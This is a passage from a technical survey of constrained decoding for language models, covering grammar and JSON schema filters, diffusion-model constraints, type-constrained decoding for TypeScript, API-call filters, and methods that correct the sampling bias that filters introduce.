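|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| No filter | – | 65% | – | 13% |

All the rows except OpenAI's use the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B. OpenAI's service rejected most schemas but almost always produced valid output for those it accepted. Outlines exceeded the 40-second time limits in many cases, so its low figures are partly due to slowness. The engine versions date from around January 2025, and newer ones may do better.

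Geng and colleagues also ran the four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to load a schema in only 3 categories, but it allowed invalid data in 38. Guidance failed to load a schema in 25 categories and allowed invalid data in just one. A loading error is easier to deal with because the developer sees it before generation starts. When an engine can silently ignore part of a schema, a separate validator should check its finished outputs.

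Newer tools have gaps too. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues' tool could compile 81% to 83% of the schemas in the same benchmark, depending on the vocabulary, even with the fields in a fixed order. With one vocabulary, most of the failures came from features the tool doesn't support.

Programming languages cause similar problems. In the tests by Li and colleagues, LLGuidance gave an error because the Go grammar was too complex, and the Formatron engine blocked about a third of valid SQL queries. All the engines should in principle compute the same masks, so these differences are software faults.

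Even a perfect filter may have little effect if the grammar rules out few of the model's mistakes. When Llama 3.2 1B always picked its most probable token, a Go grammar left its pass rate on one set of programming tasks unchanged at 5.6% and raised it on another from 13.1% to 13.2%. On JSON tasks, a general JSON grammar raised the share of correct answers from 55.6% to 56.6%, while grammars made from each task's schema raised it to 68.7%. A schema specifies the field names and types, so it rules out many more wrong answers.

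### Models that fill in tokens out of order

Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill in some of them on each pass, in any order, until none remain. The unfinished text therefore has gaps, and an ordinary incremental parser, which reads from left to right, can't get past the first one.

Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, replace the prefix test with a more general test of whether the gaps in a text can be filled to produce a valid program. The text `int □() { □ 2; }`, where each □ is a gap, passes because it can be completed as `int main() { return 2; }`.

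Let C be the set of all texts that contain the fixed pieces in the right order, with anything in the gaps. The valid completions are the texts in both L and C. Because a finite-state machine can recognise C, a standard result in formal language theory shows that a context-free grammar can describe this overlap. The filter accepts a proposed token only if the overlap contains at least one program. Building the whole grammar for the overlap would be slow, so the algorithm searches for one valid program and stops when it finds one.

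Without a filter, 40.5% of the C++ programs from Dream 7B, an open diffusion model, had valid syntax. The filter raised this to 58.7%. The other attempts ran out of space or had too many proposals rejected. Letting the algorithm finish those programs with any valid filling raised the share with valid syntax to 99.4%, but almost all the programs finished this way were wrong, and the share that passed the tests rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%.

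The test also ignores the size of the gaps. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C loop header that starts with `for (` and has a single blank before the closing bracket. The header needs two semicolons, which normally take two tokens. The filter accepts the closing bracket anyway, because it allows any number of tokens in the gap, and the model gets stuck.

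Zhang and colleagues' own method, LAVE, uses the fact that a diffusion model predicts every blank position at once. When the model proposes a token, LAVE samples from these predictions to fill the blanks before the last fixed token. It does this ten times and checks each result with an ordinary parser. If at least one result is a completable prefix, LAVE accepts the token, since that filling fits the gaps exactly. If all ten fail, it rejects the token, even though another filling might have worked. In a test on C++ texts with known solutions, ten samples were enough to find a valid filling 97% to 98% of the time.

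With LAVE, 96.0% of Dream 7B's C++ programs had valid syntax on the first attempt, compared with 87.6% for the method by Mündler and colleagues and 76.2% without a filter. LAVE also raised the share that passed the tests from 25.6% without a filter to 33.5%. Zhang and colleagues used four times as many passes per program as the earlier study, so the figures from the two studies aren't comparable. Forcing the model to write from left to right, so that an ordinary filter would work, produced valid syntax in only 83.1% of programs. In one case Zhang and colleagues examined, the model repeated the same `if` statement until it reached the length limit.

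Filling several positions at once creates another problem, because tokens that are valid separately can be invalid together. In the bracket language, suppose the text is `((` followed by two blanks. The token `))` could go in the first blank, followed by END, or in the second, after `()`, but not in both.

Some methods therefore choose all the tokens jointly. They build a graph in which each path is a valid way to fill the blanks, then find the most probable path or sample one according to its probability. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) does this without approximation, but only for constraints that a finite-state machine can express, which excludes unlimited nesting.

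Cao and colleagues extend the approach to nested JSON. Earlier exact methods kept their tables small by requiring the fields in a fixed order, which blocks valid outputs. *DConstrain* stores general instructions for how each token changes the parser's state, then applies them during generation to the current stack and list of completed fields. On 2,495 tasks that involved calling software tools, every output followed its schema. Allowing the fields in any order raised the accuracy of DiffusionGemma, a Google model, from 37.3% to 81.6%.

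Other methods correct the draft as it develops, without guaranteeing valid output. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict whether an unfinished program would pass its tests, and used it to find and revise the parts most likely to be wrong. On a set of C++ tasks, this raised the share of Dream-Coder 7B's programs with valid syntax from 67.1% to 79.3%, well short of what a filter can achieve. The share that passed the tests rose from 34.1% to 65.2%, because the method targets wrong behaviour as well as broken syntax.

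## Filtering for declared names and types

A grammar filter lets through the `depth` and "3x4" versions of `area`. To block them, a filter has to track what the program has declared so far and determine the type of each expression.

### Tracking the variables in scope

*Structured Generative Models of Natural Source Code* (Maddison and Tarlow, 2014) describes an early model that does the first of these jobs. The model predates large language models and generates C# as a syntax tree, in which each statement branches into its parts. It starts at the root and repeatedly expands the leftmost unfinished branch until only words and symbols of the language remain. This order matches the order of the text, so all the code to the left is already known at each step.

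As the tree grows, the software updates a set S of the variables in scope. It adds the parameters of a method (a function inside a class), variables declared within the method, and any class variables declared earlier in the class. When the tree needs a name, the model first chooses between "local" and "global". If it chooses local, it scores each variable in S using its name, its type, and how recently the program declared it and assigned it a value. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula as a grammar filter, using the variables in S in place of the allowed tokens, so variables outside S have probability zero. This restriction is part of the model, so during training the model only has to learn to choose among the available variables.

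The scope set made programs much easier to predict. On C# solutions by programmers not in the training data, the average number of bits needed to predict each token fell from 3.28 to 2.33. The entire reduction came from choosing words and symbols, while the shape of the tree took slightly more bits to predict.

The global option can produce any identifier, declared or not. Maddison and Tarlow needed it because their software doesn't track names from libraries or class variables declared further down. In the test programs, 17,518 of 45,118 identifiers (39%) used this option. This kind of filtering therefore guarantees correct scope only for names chosen through the local option, so Allamanis and colleagues' later statement that it "always produces correct code" is wrong even for scope. Removing the global option would guarantee that every name had a declaration, but it would block calls to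 libraries.

The model doesn't enforce types either. One of its sample loops contains `i = i.Replace("X", i)`, where `i` is a whole number and `Replace` works only on text.

### Why grammars and type checkers aren't enough

A context-free rule works the same way wherever it applies, so a rule that allows a name in an expression can't depend on an earlier declaration. The parser can't use its stack to compare the name with its declaration either, because the comparison needs the declaration's characters in their original order and a stack returns the last one first. Reading the characters also removes them from the stack, so they aren't available if the program uses the name again.

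If a language had a fixed list of n names, a grammar could include a separate copy of its rules for every possible set of declared names. There are 2ⁿ such sets, so 20 names would require over a million copies.

An attribute grammar solves this by attaching values to the syntax tree, along with rules for computing them. *Neural Attribute Machines for Program Generation* (Amodio, Chaudhuri and Reps, 2017) uses one to express two rules for C programs: a variable must be declared before it is used, and its type must fit the place where it appears. Each declaration adds an entry to a table of names, which passes on to later statements. Each expression looks up its names in the table and passes its own type up the tree. In `width + "x" + height`, both plus signs join text and a number to produce text, so the result doesn't match the declared return type.

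An ordinary type checker does the same calculation, but only on a finished tree. Suppose `num` holds a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text, so if the software added the missing bracket, a checker would report that `num` has the wrong type. But the model could make the code valid by continuing with `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. A filter therefore has to work out which types the expression could still have when it is finished.

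### How type-constrained decoding works

Mündler and colleagues use this fragment to compare a grammar filter with their type filter, which they call type-constrained decoding. They consider five continuations of `parseInt(num`:

| Continuation | Effect | Grammar filter | Type filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Ends the statement inside an open bracket | Blocks | Blocks |
| `ber` | Turns `num` into the undeclared name `number` | Allows | Blocks |
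| `()` | Calls a number as if it were a function | Allows | Blocks |
| `, 10)` | Passes a number where the function needs text | Allows | Blocks |
| `.toString()` | Converts the number to text | Allows | Allows |

Without a filter, the open model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. With the type filter, it wrote `.toString()` and finished the program correctly.

The filter is a prefix automaton, a machine that reads the program one character at a time and moves between states. Each state records the current position in the syntax and a type environment, which lists the available names with their types. The automaton can be in several states at once, because `num` might be a complete name or the start of a longer one. By definition, every state it can reach has a path to a finished, valid program. To test a token, the filter feeds its characters to the automaton. If any state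 remains, the text with that token added can still be completed into a valid program.

Mündler and colleagues build this automaton from smaller ones for names, literal values (such as `42` or `"x"`), expressions and statements. They prove that joining the parts preserves the property.

The type environment changes as the program grows. A declaration adds a name, a function body starts with the function's parameters in scope, and the end of a block removes the names declared inside it. The environment also marks constants, so the filter can block assignments to them. An expression can use only names already in the environment. The filter therefore blocks `depth` in `area` immediately, even though a declaration further down the file could have made it legal.

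A function body can't end until every path through it returns a value of the declared type. In one test, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor but returned nothing if the loop found none. The filter blocked the closing brace, and the model added `return 1;`.

The hardest part is deciding whether an unfinished expression can still reach the required type. The filter does this in two steps:

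1. It lists the types that the expression could have without any further operations. If the program has declared `x` as a number and `xy` as text, the fragment `x` could still become either, but `xy` can only be text.
2. It searches for a series of operations that leads from one of those types to the required one. Types are the points of a graph, and operations are the links between them.

For `num`, the search starts at "number". The operation `.toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function with `()` leads to "text", which is the goal. The search doesn't have to find arguments for the operations, because a literal value of the right type always works.

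The search also has to account for TypeScript's operator precedence. Appending `.length` to `width + "x"` affects only `"x"`, so the whole expression becomes a sum of two numbers.

Without a limit, the search might never end. In TypeScript, a value's `valueOf` method is a function that returns a value of the same type. That function has its own `valueOf` method, and so on, producing ever more complex types. The search therefore skips any type more complex than both its starting point and its goal, unless that type leads to a basic type it hasn't seen yet. Skipping types can only make the filter block more programs, so it stays sound but becomes incomplete.

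Checking a token this way is slow, so the software draws one token from the network's probabilities and checks only that one instead of computing a full mask. If the check fails, it sets the token's probability to zero and draws again. As with retrying whole programs, the rejected draws don't change the ratios between valid choices, so the result is the same as with a mask. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token drawn passed the check 99.4% of the time. When Mündler and colleagues tried computing full masks, every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

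### Results on TypeScript

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on TypeScript versions of two standard sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval (159 tasks, with four attempts each) and MBPP (384 tasks, with one attempt each). The models wrote programs from descriptions, translated them from Python, and repaired programs that had failed to compile. These are the results for writing HumanEval programs from descriptions, out of 636 attempts per model:

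| Model | Compile failures without filter | With perfect syntax | With type filter | Passed tests without filter | With type filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 92 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 41 | 13 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 13 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 25 | 5 | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 71 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
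| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

The "perfect syntax" column shows the result if a grammar filter had fixed every program with a syntax error. Compile failures would have fallen by an average of only 9%, as expected when 94% of compilation errors come from failed type checks. The type filter reduced compile failures by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

The gains in functional correctness were smaller. Across both sets of tasks, the share of programs that passed the tests rose by a relative 3.5% when models wrote code from descriptions and 5.0% when they translated code (5.5% in the paper's introduction). For repairing code, the share rose by a relative 37%, from a much lower starting point. Gemma 2 2B, for example, correctly repaired 11.6% of the broken HumanEval programs without the filter and 20.9% with it.

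Programs that compiled only because of the filter were more likely to pass the tests when a stronger model wrote them. With Qwen2.5 32B, 15 more HumanEval programs compiled, and about 14 of them passed. With Gemma 2 2B, 59 more compiled, but only about 7 passed. This fits an objection in *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) that filtering excludes badly typed programs without teaching the model how types work.

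The table probably overstates the filter's effect. Because the filter supports only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without it and used it only to regenerate the failures. Some of those would have compiled on a second attempt without any filter. In the Structured Text study, four plain retries fixed about half of the failures. Mündler and colleagues did not compare their filter with plain retries, and Biagiola and colleagues dispute its benefit after running it on every program.

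Most of the remaining compile failures came from programs that never finished. In one, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. The filter steered it to `.toString` instead, and the model then wrote an endless chain of legal text operations.

The filter increased the median time per task by an average of 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Mündler and colleagues expect a faster implementation to reduce the overhead, since theirs is unoptimised Python.

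The lack of some language features would be harder to fix. The filter doesn't support classes or types defined by the programmer, imports of most libraries, functions used before their declaration, or generic functions, which work with several types. Short benchmark tasks can often be solved without these features, but a typical TypeScript project needs them. The official compiler, which supports all of them, has 427,105 lines of code.

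### ChopChop: a framework for other rules

Mündler and colleagues' filter works only for TypeScript's types, and it handles grammar and types in the same code. ChopChop, a framework by Nagy and colleagues, handles the two separately. A developer supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that remove invalid syntax trees from a set. The framework then computes which tokens to block.

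Nagy and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop checks this text in four steps:

1. It lists the ways to read the last symbol. The `2` could be a complete number or the start of a longer one.
2. It builds the set of all syntax trees that some continuation could produce.
3. It applies the pruners. One removes every tree that contains an even number, and the other removes every tree with an odd total.
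4. It checks whether any tree is left.

Here the text passes because `1+221` satisfies both rules. If the model wrote another `+`, the `2` would be complete, no tree would be left, and ChopChop would block the token.

These sets are usually infinite, so ChopChop stores them as finite descriptions that refer back to themselves. For example, a sum is either a number or a sum followed by a plus sign and a number. The pruners work directly on these descriptions.

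The pruner for TypeScript works like a type checker for sets of programs. If the result must be a number, it reduces the set containing `x + 6` and `false` to just `x + 6`. Function calls are harder because an unfinished function name could stand for functions of many types, each with different arguments. The pruner therefore checks the arguments only once the name is complete. This delay weakens the pruning little, because a model that writes from left to right always finishes the function's name before it starts the arguments.

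Nagy and colleagues tested this pruner on 72 MBPP tasks that need no arrays, text or other features outside their small subset of TypeScript. They used three models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters at five levels of randomness. These are the shares of runs that produced a program that compiled:

| Method | All settings | Least random | Most random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 90% | 26% |
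| Grammar filter | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| ChopChop with types | 86% | 97% | 60% |
| Mündler and colleagues' filter | 96% | 92% | 95% |

The grammar filter did worse than no filter because its grammar covers only the small subset, so it blocked many programs that would have compiled. ChopChop's type filter has the same limitation. The filter by Mündler and colleagues supports more of the language, which helped most at the random settings, where the models often ignored the instruction to stay within the subset. Nagy and colleagues checked only whether the programs compiled, so these results don't show whether the filters made more programs correct.

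ChopChop can also enforce a rule that has nothing to do with types. In one test, models had to rewrite ten short programs in a small invented language without changing what they computed. From a list of algebraic rules, such as x + y = y + x, ChopChop built a compact description of all the programs it could prove equivalent to the original, and a pruner removed everything else. When the prompt showed the models how to mark off their code, 124 of 150 runs produced an equivalent program, compared with 39 with a grammar filter and 26 with no filter.

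In this test's invented language, a row of names is a valid function call, so the grammar filter accepted one model's English sentence as code. ChopChop blocks such sentences because their words are undefined names.

Even a precise filter can detect a mistake too late. In a run with only the grammar filter, CodeLlama 7B declared `divisors` as a constant and later wrote code to subtract 1 from it inside a loop. A type filter would block the subtraction, but the mistake was the word `const` several lines earlier, which the model can no longer change. Nagy and colleagues report that models rarely recover from such conflicts. At best, they fill the rest of the program with useless but legal code, such as comments.

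ChopChop is also slow. On the TypeScript tasks, it added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to CodeLlama 13B, which takes about 81 milliseconds per token on its own.

### Filters that prevent invented calls

A type filter can block calls to nonexistent functions only if it has a list of existing functions. For ordinary libraries, a language server, the program behind autocompletion in code editors, can provide this list. According to Mündler and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues used a language server to restrict what a model can write after the dot in an expression like `num.toString`.

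Web services need a different source. A program calls a web service by sending a request with certain parameters to an address, called an endpoint. A compiler treats the address as ordinary text, so a request to an invented address passes the type check. Many services publish a machine-readable list of their endpoints and parameters in a format called OpenAPI.

In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) turn these specifications into filters for JavaScript code. Once the model has chosen a type of request, such as reading or sending data, the filter allows only addresses that accept that type. The address determines which parameters are legal, and each parameter's name determines what kind of value can follow. The filter also blocks duplicate parameters and prevents the model from ending the list before it contains every required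 one.

They tested 24 open models on 395 artificial tasks for four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. When the models had to choose the endpoint themselves, those that produced runnable code invented an average of 31% of their endpoints. When the task supplied the endpoint, 39% of the programs contained invented parameters. The filter reduced both figures to zero. Without the filter, putting the documentation of likely endpoints in the prompt reduced invented endpoints by 82%.

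The filter also raised the average share of correct programs from 13% to 28% when the model chose the endpoint, and from 26% to 57% when the task supplied it. These averages leave out models that produced no runnable code, and the filter made several of those models usable, so the averages with and without it cover somewhat different sets of models. Results for a single model avoid this problem, and Code Llama 70B went from 30% to 50% when it chose the endpoint. GPT-4o, which Maninger and colleagues couldn't filter, reached 58%.

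Most programs generated with the filter in the harder setting were incorrect, because an endpoint that exists can still be the wrong one. Among models that produced some runnable code, the filter lowered the share of programs that ran from 92% to 81% when the model chose the endpoint. It also slowed generation by 67% to 76%, although Maninger and colleagues didn't optimise their software for speed.

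On 28 tasks from real projects, the filter again eliminated invented endpoints and parameters and raised average correctness. However, 6 of 23 models did worse with the filter when they had to choose the endpoint.

The guarantee covers only the request itself. If the program passes a variable as a parameter, the filter can't control the variable's value or type. The specification also has to be up to date, because an old one would allow endpoints that no longer exist and block new ones.

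### Where an exact filter becomes infeasible

A sound and complete filter for declared names is possible if the filter has a list of every name that libraries provide. If a language requires names to be declared before use, the legal names at any point form a finite list. If declarations can come later, as in TypeScript, the filter can allow an undeclared name, record it, and forbid the end token until the program has declared it. But a misspelled name then goes undetected until the end of the file.

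Richer rules can make it impossible to build an exact filter, meaning one that is both sound and complete. Such a filter could also check finished programs, because a program is valid exactly when the filter allows each of its tokens in turn and then the end token. So if no algorithm can decide whether finished programs are valid, no exact filter can exist.

It may be hard to tell whether an unfinished program can be completed, even when finished programs are easy to check. In a hypothetical language, each text consists of a program, a `#` and a row of strokes, and is valid if the program stops after exactly as many steps as there are strokes. Software can check a finished text by running the program for that many steps. But a text that ends at the `#` can be completed only if the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

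Nagy and colleagues claim that no exact test exists for type safety, citing Wells's proof that type checking is undecidable in System F, a theoretical language with generic functions. Their framework's finite descriptions also can't exactly represent the set of well-typed programs, even in a very simple language. In practice, ChopChop lost little precision this way. For a model that writes from left to right, the only approximation that matters is that ChopChop ignores details of types nested more than three levels deep, and no such types appeared in the generated programs. On these tasks, the missing language features mattered far more than the theoretical limit.

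Rules about the values in a program are harder still to enforce. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDecode*, give the example of a C program that computes `16 / num`, which is safe only if the earlier code guarantees that `num` isn't zero. They argue that ChopChop's sets of trees are a poor fit for this kind of rule because telling states apart by their exact values would take a separate symbol for each value.

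AGDecode instead translates the unfinished program into logical constraints and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying them, to check whether a safe completion exists. Maghera and colleagues prove that the filter is sound and complete if the solver always answers correctly. When a real solver fails to reach an answer, as sometimes happens, the filter can either reject the token, which may block a safe program, or let the model continue and check again after it has written more of the program.

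## How filtering changes which programs come out, and how to correct it

A filter can guarantee valid programs and still change which valid programs a model tends to write. Retrying leaves the relative probabilities of valid programs unchanged, but filtering usually doesn't, even when the filter is sound and complete.

Suppose a model has to add up a list, using a library whose lists have the functions `sumSquares` and `reduce` but no `sum`. The model gives `.sum` a probability of 0.9 and `.reduce` 0.1. After `.sum`, it gives `()` a probability of 0.99 and `Squares` 0.01. The filter has to allow `.sum` because it begins a valid name. It then blocks `()`, which leaves only `Squares`, so the filtered model calls the wrong function 90% of the time. Without the filter, the model would write `sumSquares` in 0.9% of attempts and `reduce` in 10%. If the invalid attempts were then discarded, 92%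 of the remaining ones would use `reduce`.

Distortion is the difference between the programs a model produces with filtering and those it would produce if it ran without filtering and its invalid outputs were discarded.

### The factor that a filter leaves out

Let x be the text so far and v a possible next token. Let z(x) be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens after x. The filter gives each allowed token the probability

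q(v | x) = P(v | x) / z(x).

Now let h(x) be the probability that the model, continuing from x without a filter, finishes with a valid program. Before the first token, h is the overall chance p that one run is valid. The target is the distribution that plain retrying produces, in which a valid program y has the probability P(y)/p. Its next-token probabilities, as *Attention Meets Reachability* shows, are

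P(v | x, valid) = P(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x).

Here P(v | x) × h(xv) is the chance that the model picks v and then finishes validly, and dividing by h(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The filter leaves out the factor h(xv), so it treats every token that could lead to a valid program as equally promising, whether the chance of finishing validly is 1 or one in a million. In the library example, h is 0.01 after `.sum` and 1 after `.reduce`.

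Computing h exactly is impractical because it requires running the network on every valid continuation and adding up their probabilities. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens and a large one check them.

### A five-bit example

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a small example that makes the distortion easy to calculate. A model writes strings of five bits, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first bit is 0, the string is valid only if the rest are also 0. If the first bit is 1, the rest can be anything. There are 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

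| String | Model | Target | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each string that starts with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each invalid string | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Both first bits are legal, so the filter leaves their probabilities at 1/2. After a 0, it forces four more 0s. The true chance of finishing validly is h = (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 after a 0, and 1 after a 1. With these factors, the first bit is 0 with probability

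(1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17.

The example is a variant of one in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested the same grammar on Mixtral 8x7B. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time without the filter. With the filter, only 30% of its strings ended in 1, because any string that began with 0 had to become 00000.

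### Which programs gain, and by how much

Multiplying the filter's probabilities over a whole program of n tokens gives

q(y) = P(y) / (z₁ × z₂ × … × zₙ),

where zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. The target divides every P(y) by the same p, but the filter divides by a product that differs between programs. The product is small when the model put much of its probability on illegal tokens along the way. Filtering therefore favours the programs that required the most intervention. For 00000 the product is 1/16, and for strings that start with 1 it is 1.

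Filtering can move at most 1 − p of the total probability away from where discarding invalid programs would put it. Each zₜ is at most 1, so both methods give every valid program at least its original probability P(y), and these original probabilities add up to p. The limit is 3% for a model that writes valid programs 97% of the time, but 95% for a model that does so only 5% of the time. Distortion is therefore mainly a problem for weak models, unfamiliar languages and unusual constraints.

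### Corrections that learn from earlier attempts

Several methods bring the distribution of filtered output closer to the target distribution. Researchers usually measure the remaining gap by KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates h from the model's own output. It starts as an ordinary filter, treating h as 1 for every completable prefix. After each program, it works backwards from the last token and lowers its estimates to account for the tokens that the filter blocked. In the five-bit example, a single run that produces 00000 lowers the estimate for an opening 0 from 1 to its true value, 1/16, because the filter blocked half the probability at each of the last four steps. The next run starts with 0 with probability 1/17.

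Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows. In practice, convergence can be very slow. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can account for an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

The tests used Mistral 7B on 30 small programming problems and 6 sentence-parsing tasks, with 2,000 samples for each. On one text-processing problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples, compared with 12 from the plain filter. On another, the plain filter produced 363 correct samples to ASAp's 69, because the filter's bias happened to favour the most likely outcome. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same set of programming problems.

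Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, object that methods like ASAp have no principled stopping rule and that their early samples can be arbitrarily biased. Their method, CARS, samples exactly from the target distribution, starting with the first program it returns. The first attempt runs without a filter. CARS then records every illegal token the model could have chosen along the way, whether or not it chose them, and subtracts their probability from later attempts. If the model chooses an illegal token that CARS hasn't recorded yet, CARS discards the whole attempt, as plain retrying would.

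Recording the illegal alternatives greatly reduces the number of rejected attempts. In a test that involved writing test scripts for the SQLite database, an older method that recorded only the mistakes the model actually made could still reject over 99% of attempts after 1,000 samples. The rejection rate for CARS had fallen to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples. The recorded probabilities apply to only one prompt, so CARS is most useful when an application needs many different programs from the same prompt.

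### Corrections that compare several programs

Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, start from a filtered program and revise it. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that approach a target distribution through a series of random changes. Each step has three parts:

1. The software picks a point in the current program and keeps the text before it.
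2. The filtered model writes a new ending.
3. The software either accepts the new program or keeps the old one, according to a rule that offsets the filter's bias.

In the simplest version, the model rewrites the whole program at every step. The software then compares the products z₁ × … × zₙ of the old and new programs, and always accepts the new program if its product is at least as large. Otherwise, it accepts the new program with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.

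In the five-bit example, it would always accept a proposed change from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but accept the reverse change only one time in 16. The chance of getting 00000 starts at 50% and falls to 27% after one step, 16% after two and 7% after five, close to the target of 5.9%.

Every intermediate program is valid, so the process can stop at any time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that an extra step never increases the distance from the target and that the distance tends to zero, provided each step has some chance of rewriting the whole program. With Llama 3.1 8B, ten steps reduced their estimate of the KL divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 on average. The reduction depended on how they chose where each rewrite started, and rewriting the whole program every time worked best.

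They also tested the method on fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running software on many automatically varied inputs. The starting inputs should be valid and diverse, but only 2 of 500 unfiltered SQLite scripts were valid. Starting from 100 filtered scripts, a fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code within an hour. Starting from scripts generated with ten steps of MCMC, it reached 32.4% to 33.7%, depending on which of three versions was used. The version closest to the target reached the fewest branches, so a smaller distortion isn't always more useful.

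In sequential Monte Carlo, the filtered model writes several programs in parallel, say ten. Each has a weight, which the software multiplies by zₜ at every step. When the weights become too uneven, the software randomly selects a new set of ten, in which heavy programs tend to appear several times and light ones tend to disappear. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models, and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to code.

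Suppose that five of ten strings in the five-bit example start with 0 and five with 1. Without the reselection step, each 00000 ends with a weight of 1/16 and each of the other strings with a weight of 1. The five copies of 00000 together have (5/16) / (5/16 + 5) = 1/17 of the total weight, as in the target. In a real run, the split varies by chance, and the result approaches the target only as the number of programs grows. If the filter's distribution is far from the target, a good approximation can require very many programs.

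The weights take almost no extra computation, since the filter needs zₜ anyway. They can also include checks too slow to run on every possible token, such as running the unfinished program on a test case. On the Spider benchmark of database queries, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53.1% of questions correctly without a filter and 55.9% with a grammar filter. Weighting the filtered programs raised this to 59.7%. The full method, which also checked that each column belonged to the right table, reached 62.0%.

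On a task of writing goals for a planning program, the weights made no significant difference. Loula and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias gave modest gains compared with the other parts of their method. For Python, they left out the grammar filter because Llama 3 70B already wrote grammatical code reliably.

### Learning the correction in advance

Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a small model to predict h. Their method, SHIM, first has the language model write 1,000 programs without a filter and checks which ones are valid. At each token, it records the parser's state, the lexer's state and the token. It then fits a simple statistical model to predict from these three features whether the finished program will be valid. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction.

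The lexer's state matters because the parser's state changes only when a symbol is complete. In a language with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`, the letters `bv` change the lexer's state, which then limits the choice to those three, but the parser's state stays the same until the operator is complete.

In tests with Mistral 7B on 14 small grammars, SHIM reduced the KL divergence on 12 and lowered the average from 0.16 with the plain filter to 0.04. ASAp, limited to 100 samples per grammar, averaged 0.35, worse than with no correction. SHIM took 2.5 seconds per program, the plain filter 3.0 and ASAp 16.6. Özgü and colleagues think SHIM was faster than the plain filter because it avoided choices that force the model into long endings. On four database queries, SHIM improved three and made one worse.

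These figures probably miss some of the worst distortion. Özgü and colleagues measured KL divergence only over valid programs that appeared in 1,000 unfiltered samples. In the Mixtral example, 00000 would almost never appear in a set that size, so the measure would leave out the string that the filter favours. SHIM also needs enough valid programs to learn from. If only 0.4% of samples are valid, as with the SQLite scripts, 1,000 samples contain about four valid programs.

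All five corrections return only valid programs, but they differ in their other guarantees and in how much extra text the language model has to write:

| Method | Match with the target | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|
| ASAp | Exact only in the limit | Earlier samples for the same prompt, sometimes thousands |
| CARS | Exact | Discarded attempts |
| MCMC | Exact only in the limit, and never worse after another step | One full or partial rewrite per step |
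| Sequential Monte Carlo | Exact only in the limit | Several programs in parallel, such as ten |
| SHIM | No guarantee | 1,000 programs per grammar and model, once |

Retrying until a program is valid is also exact. If a fraction p of unfiltered programs are valid, it takes 1/p attempts on average, so a correction that generates ten programs to return one saves work only if p is below about 10%. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the filter switched on.

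### Do strict formats make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether constraints make models reason less well, and distortion is one possible cause. According to *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON structure instead of writing freely. The paper also cites a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a grammar limits what a model can express if it permits only a finite set of outputs, with no room for reasoning.

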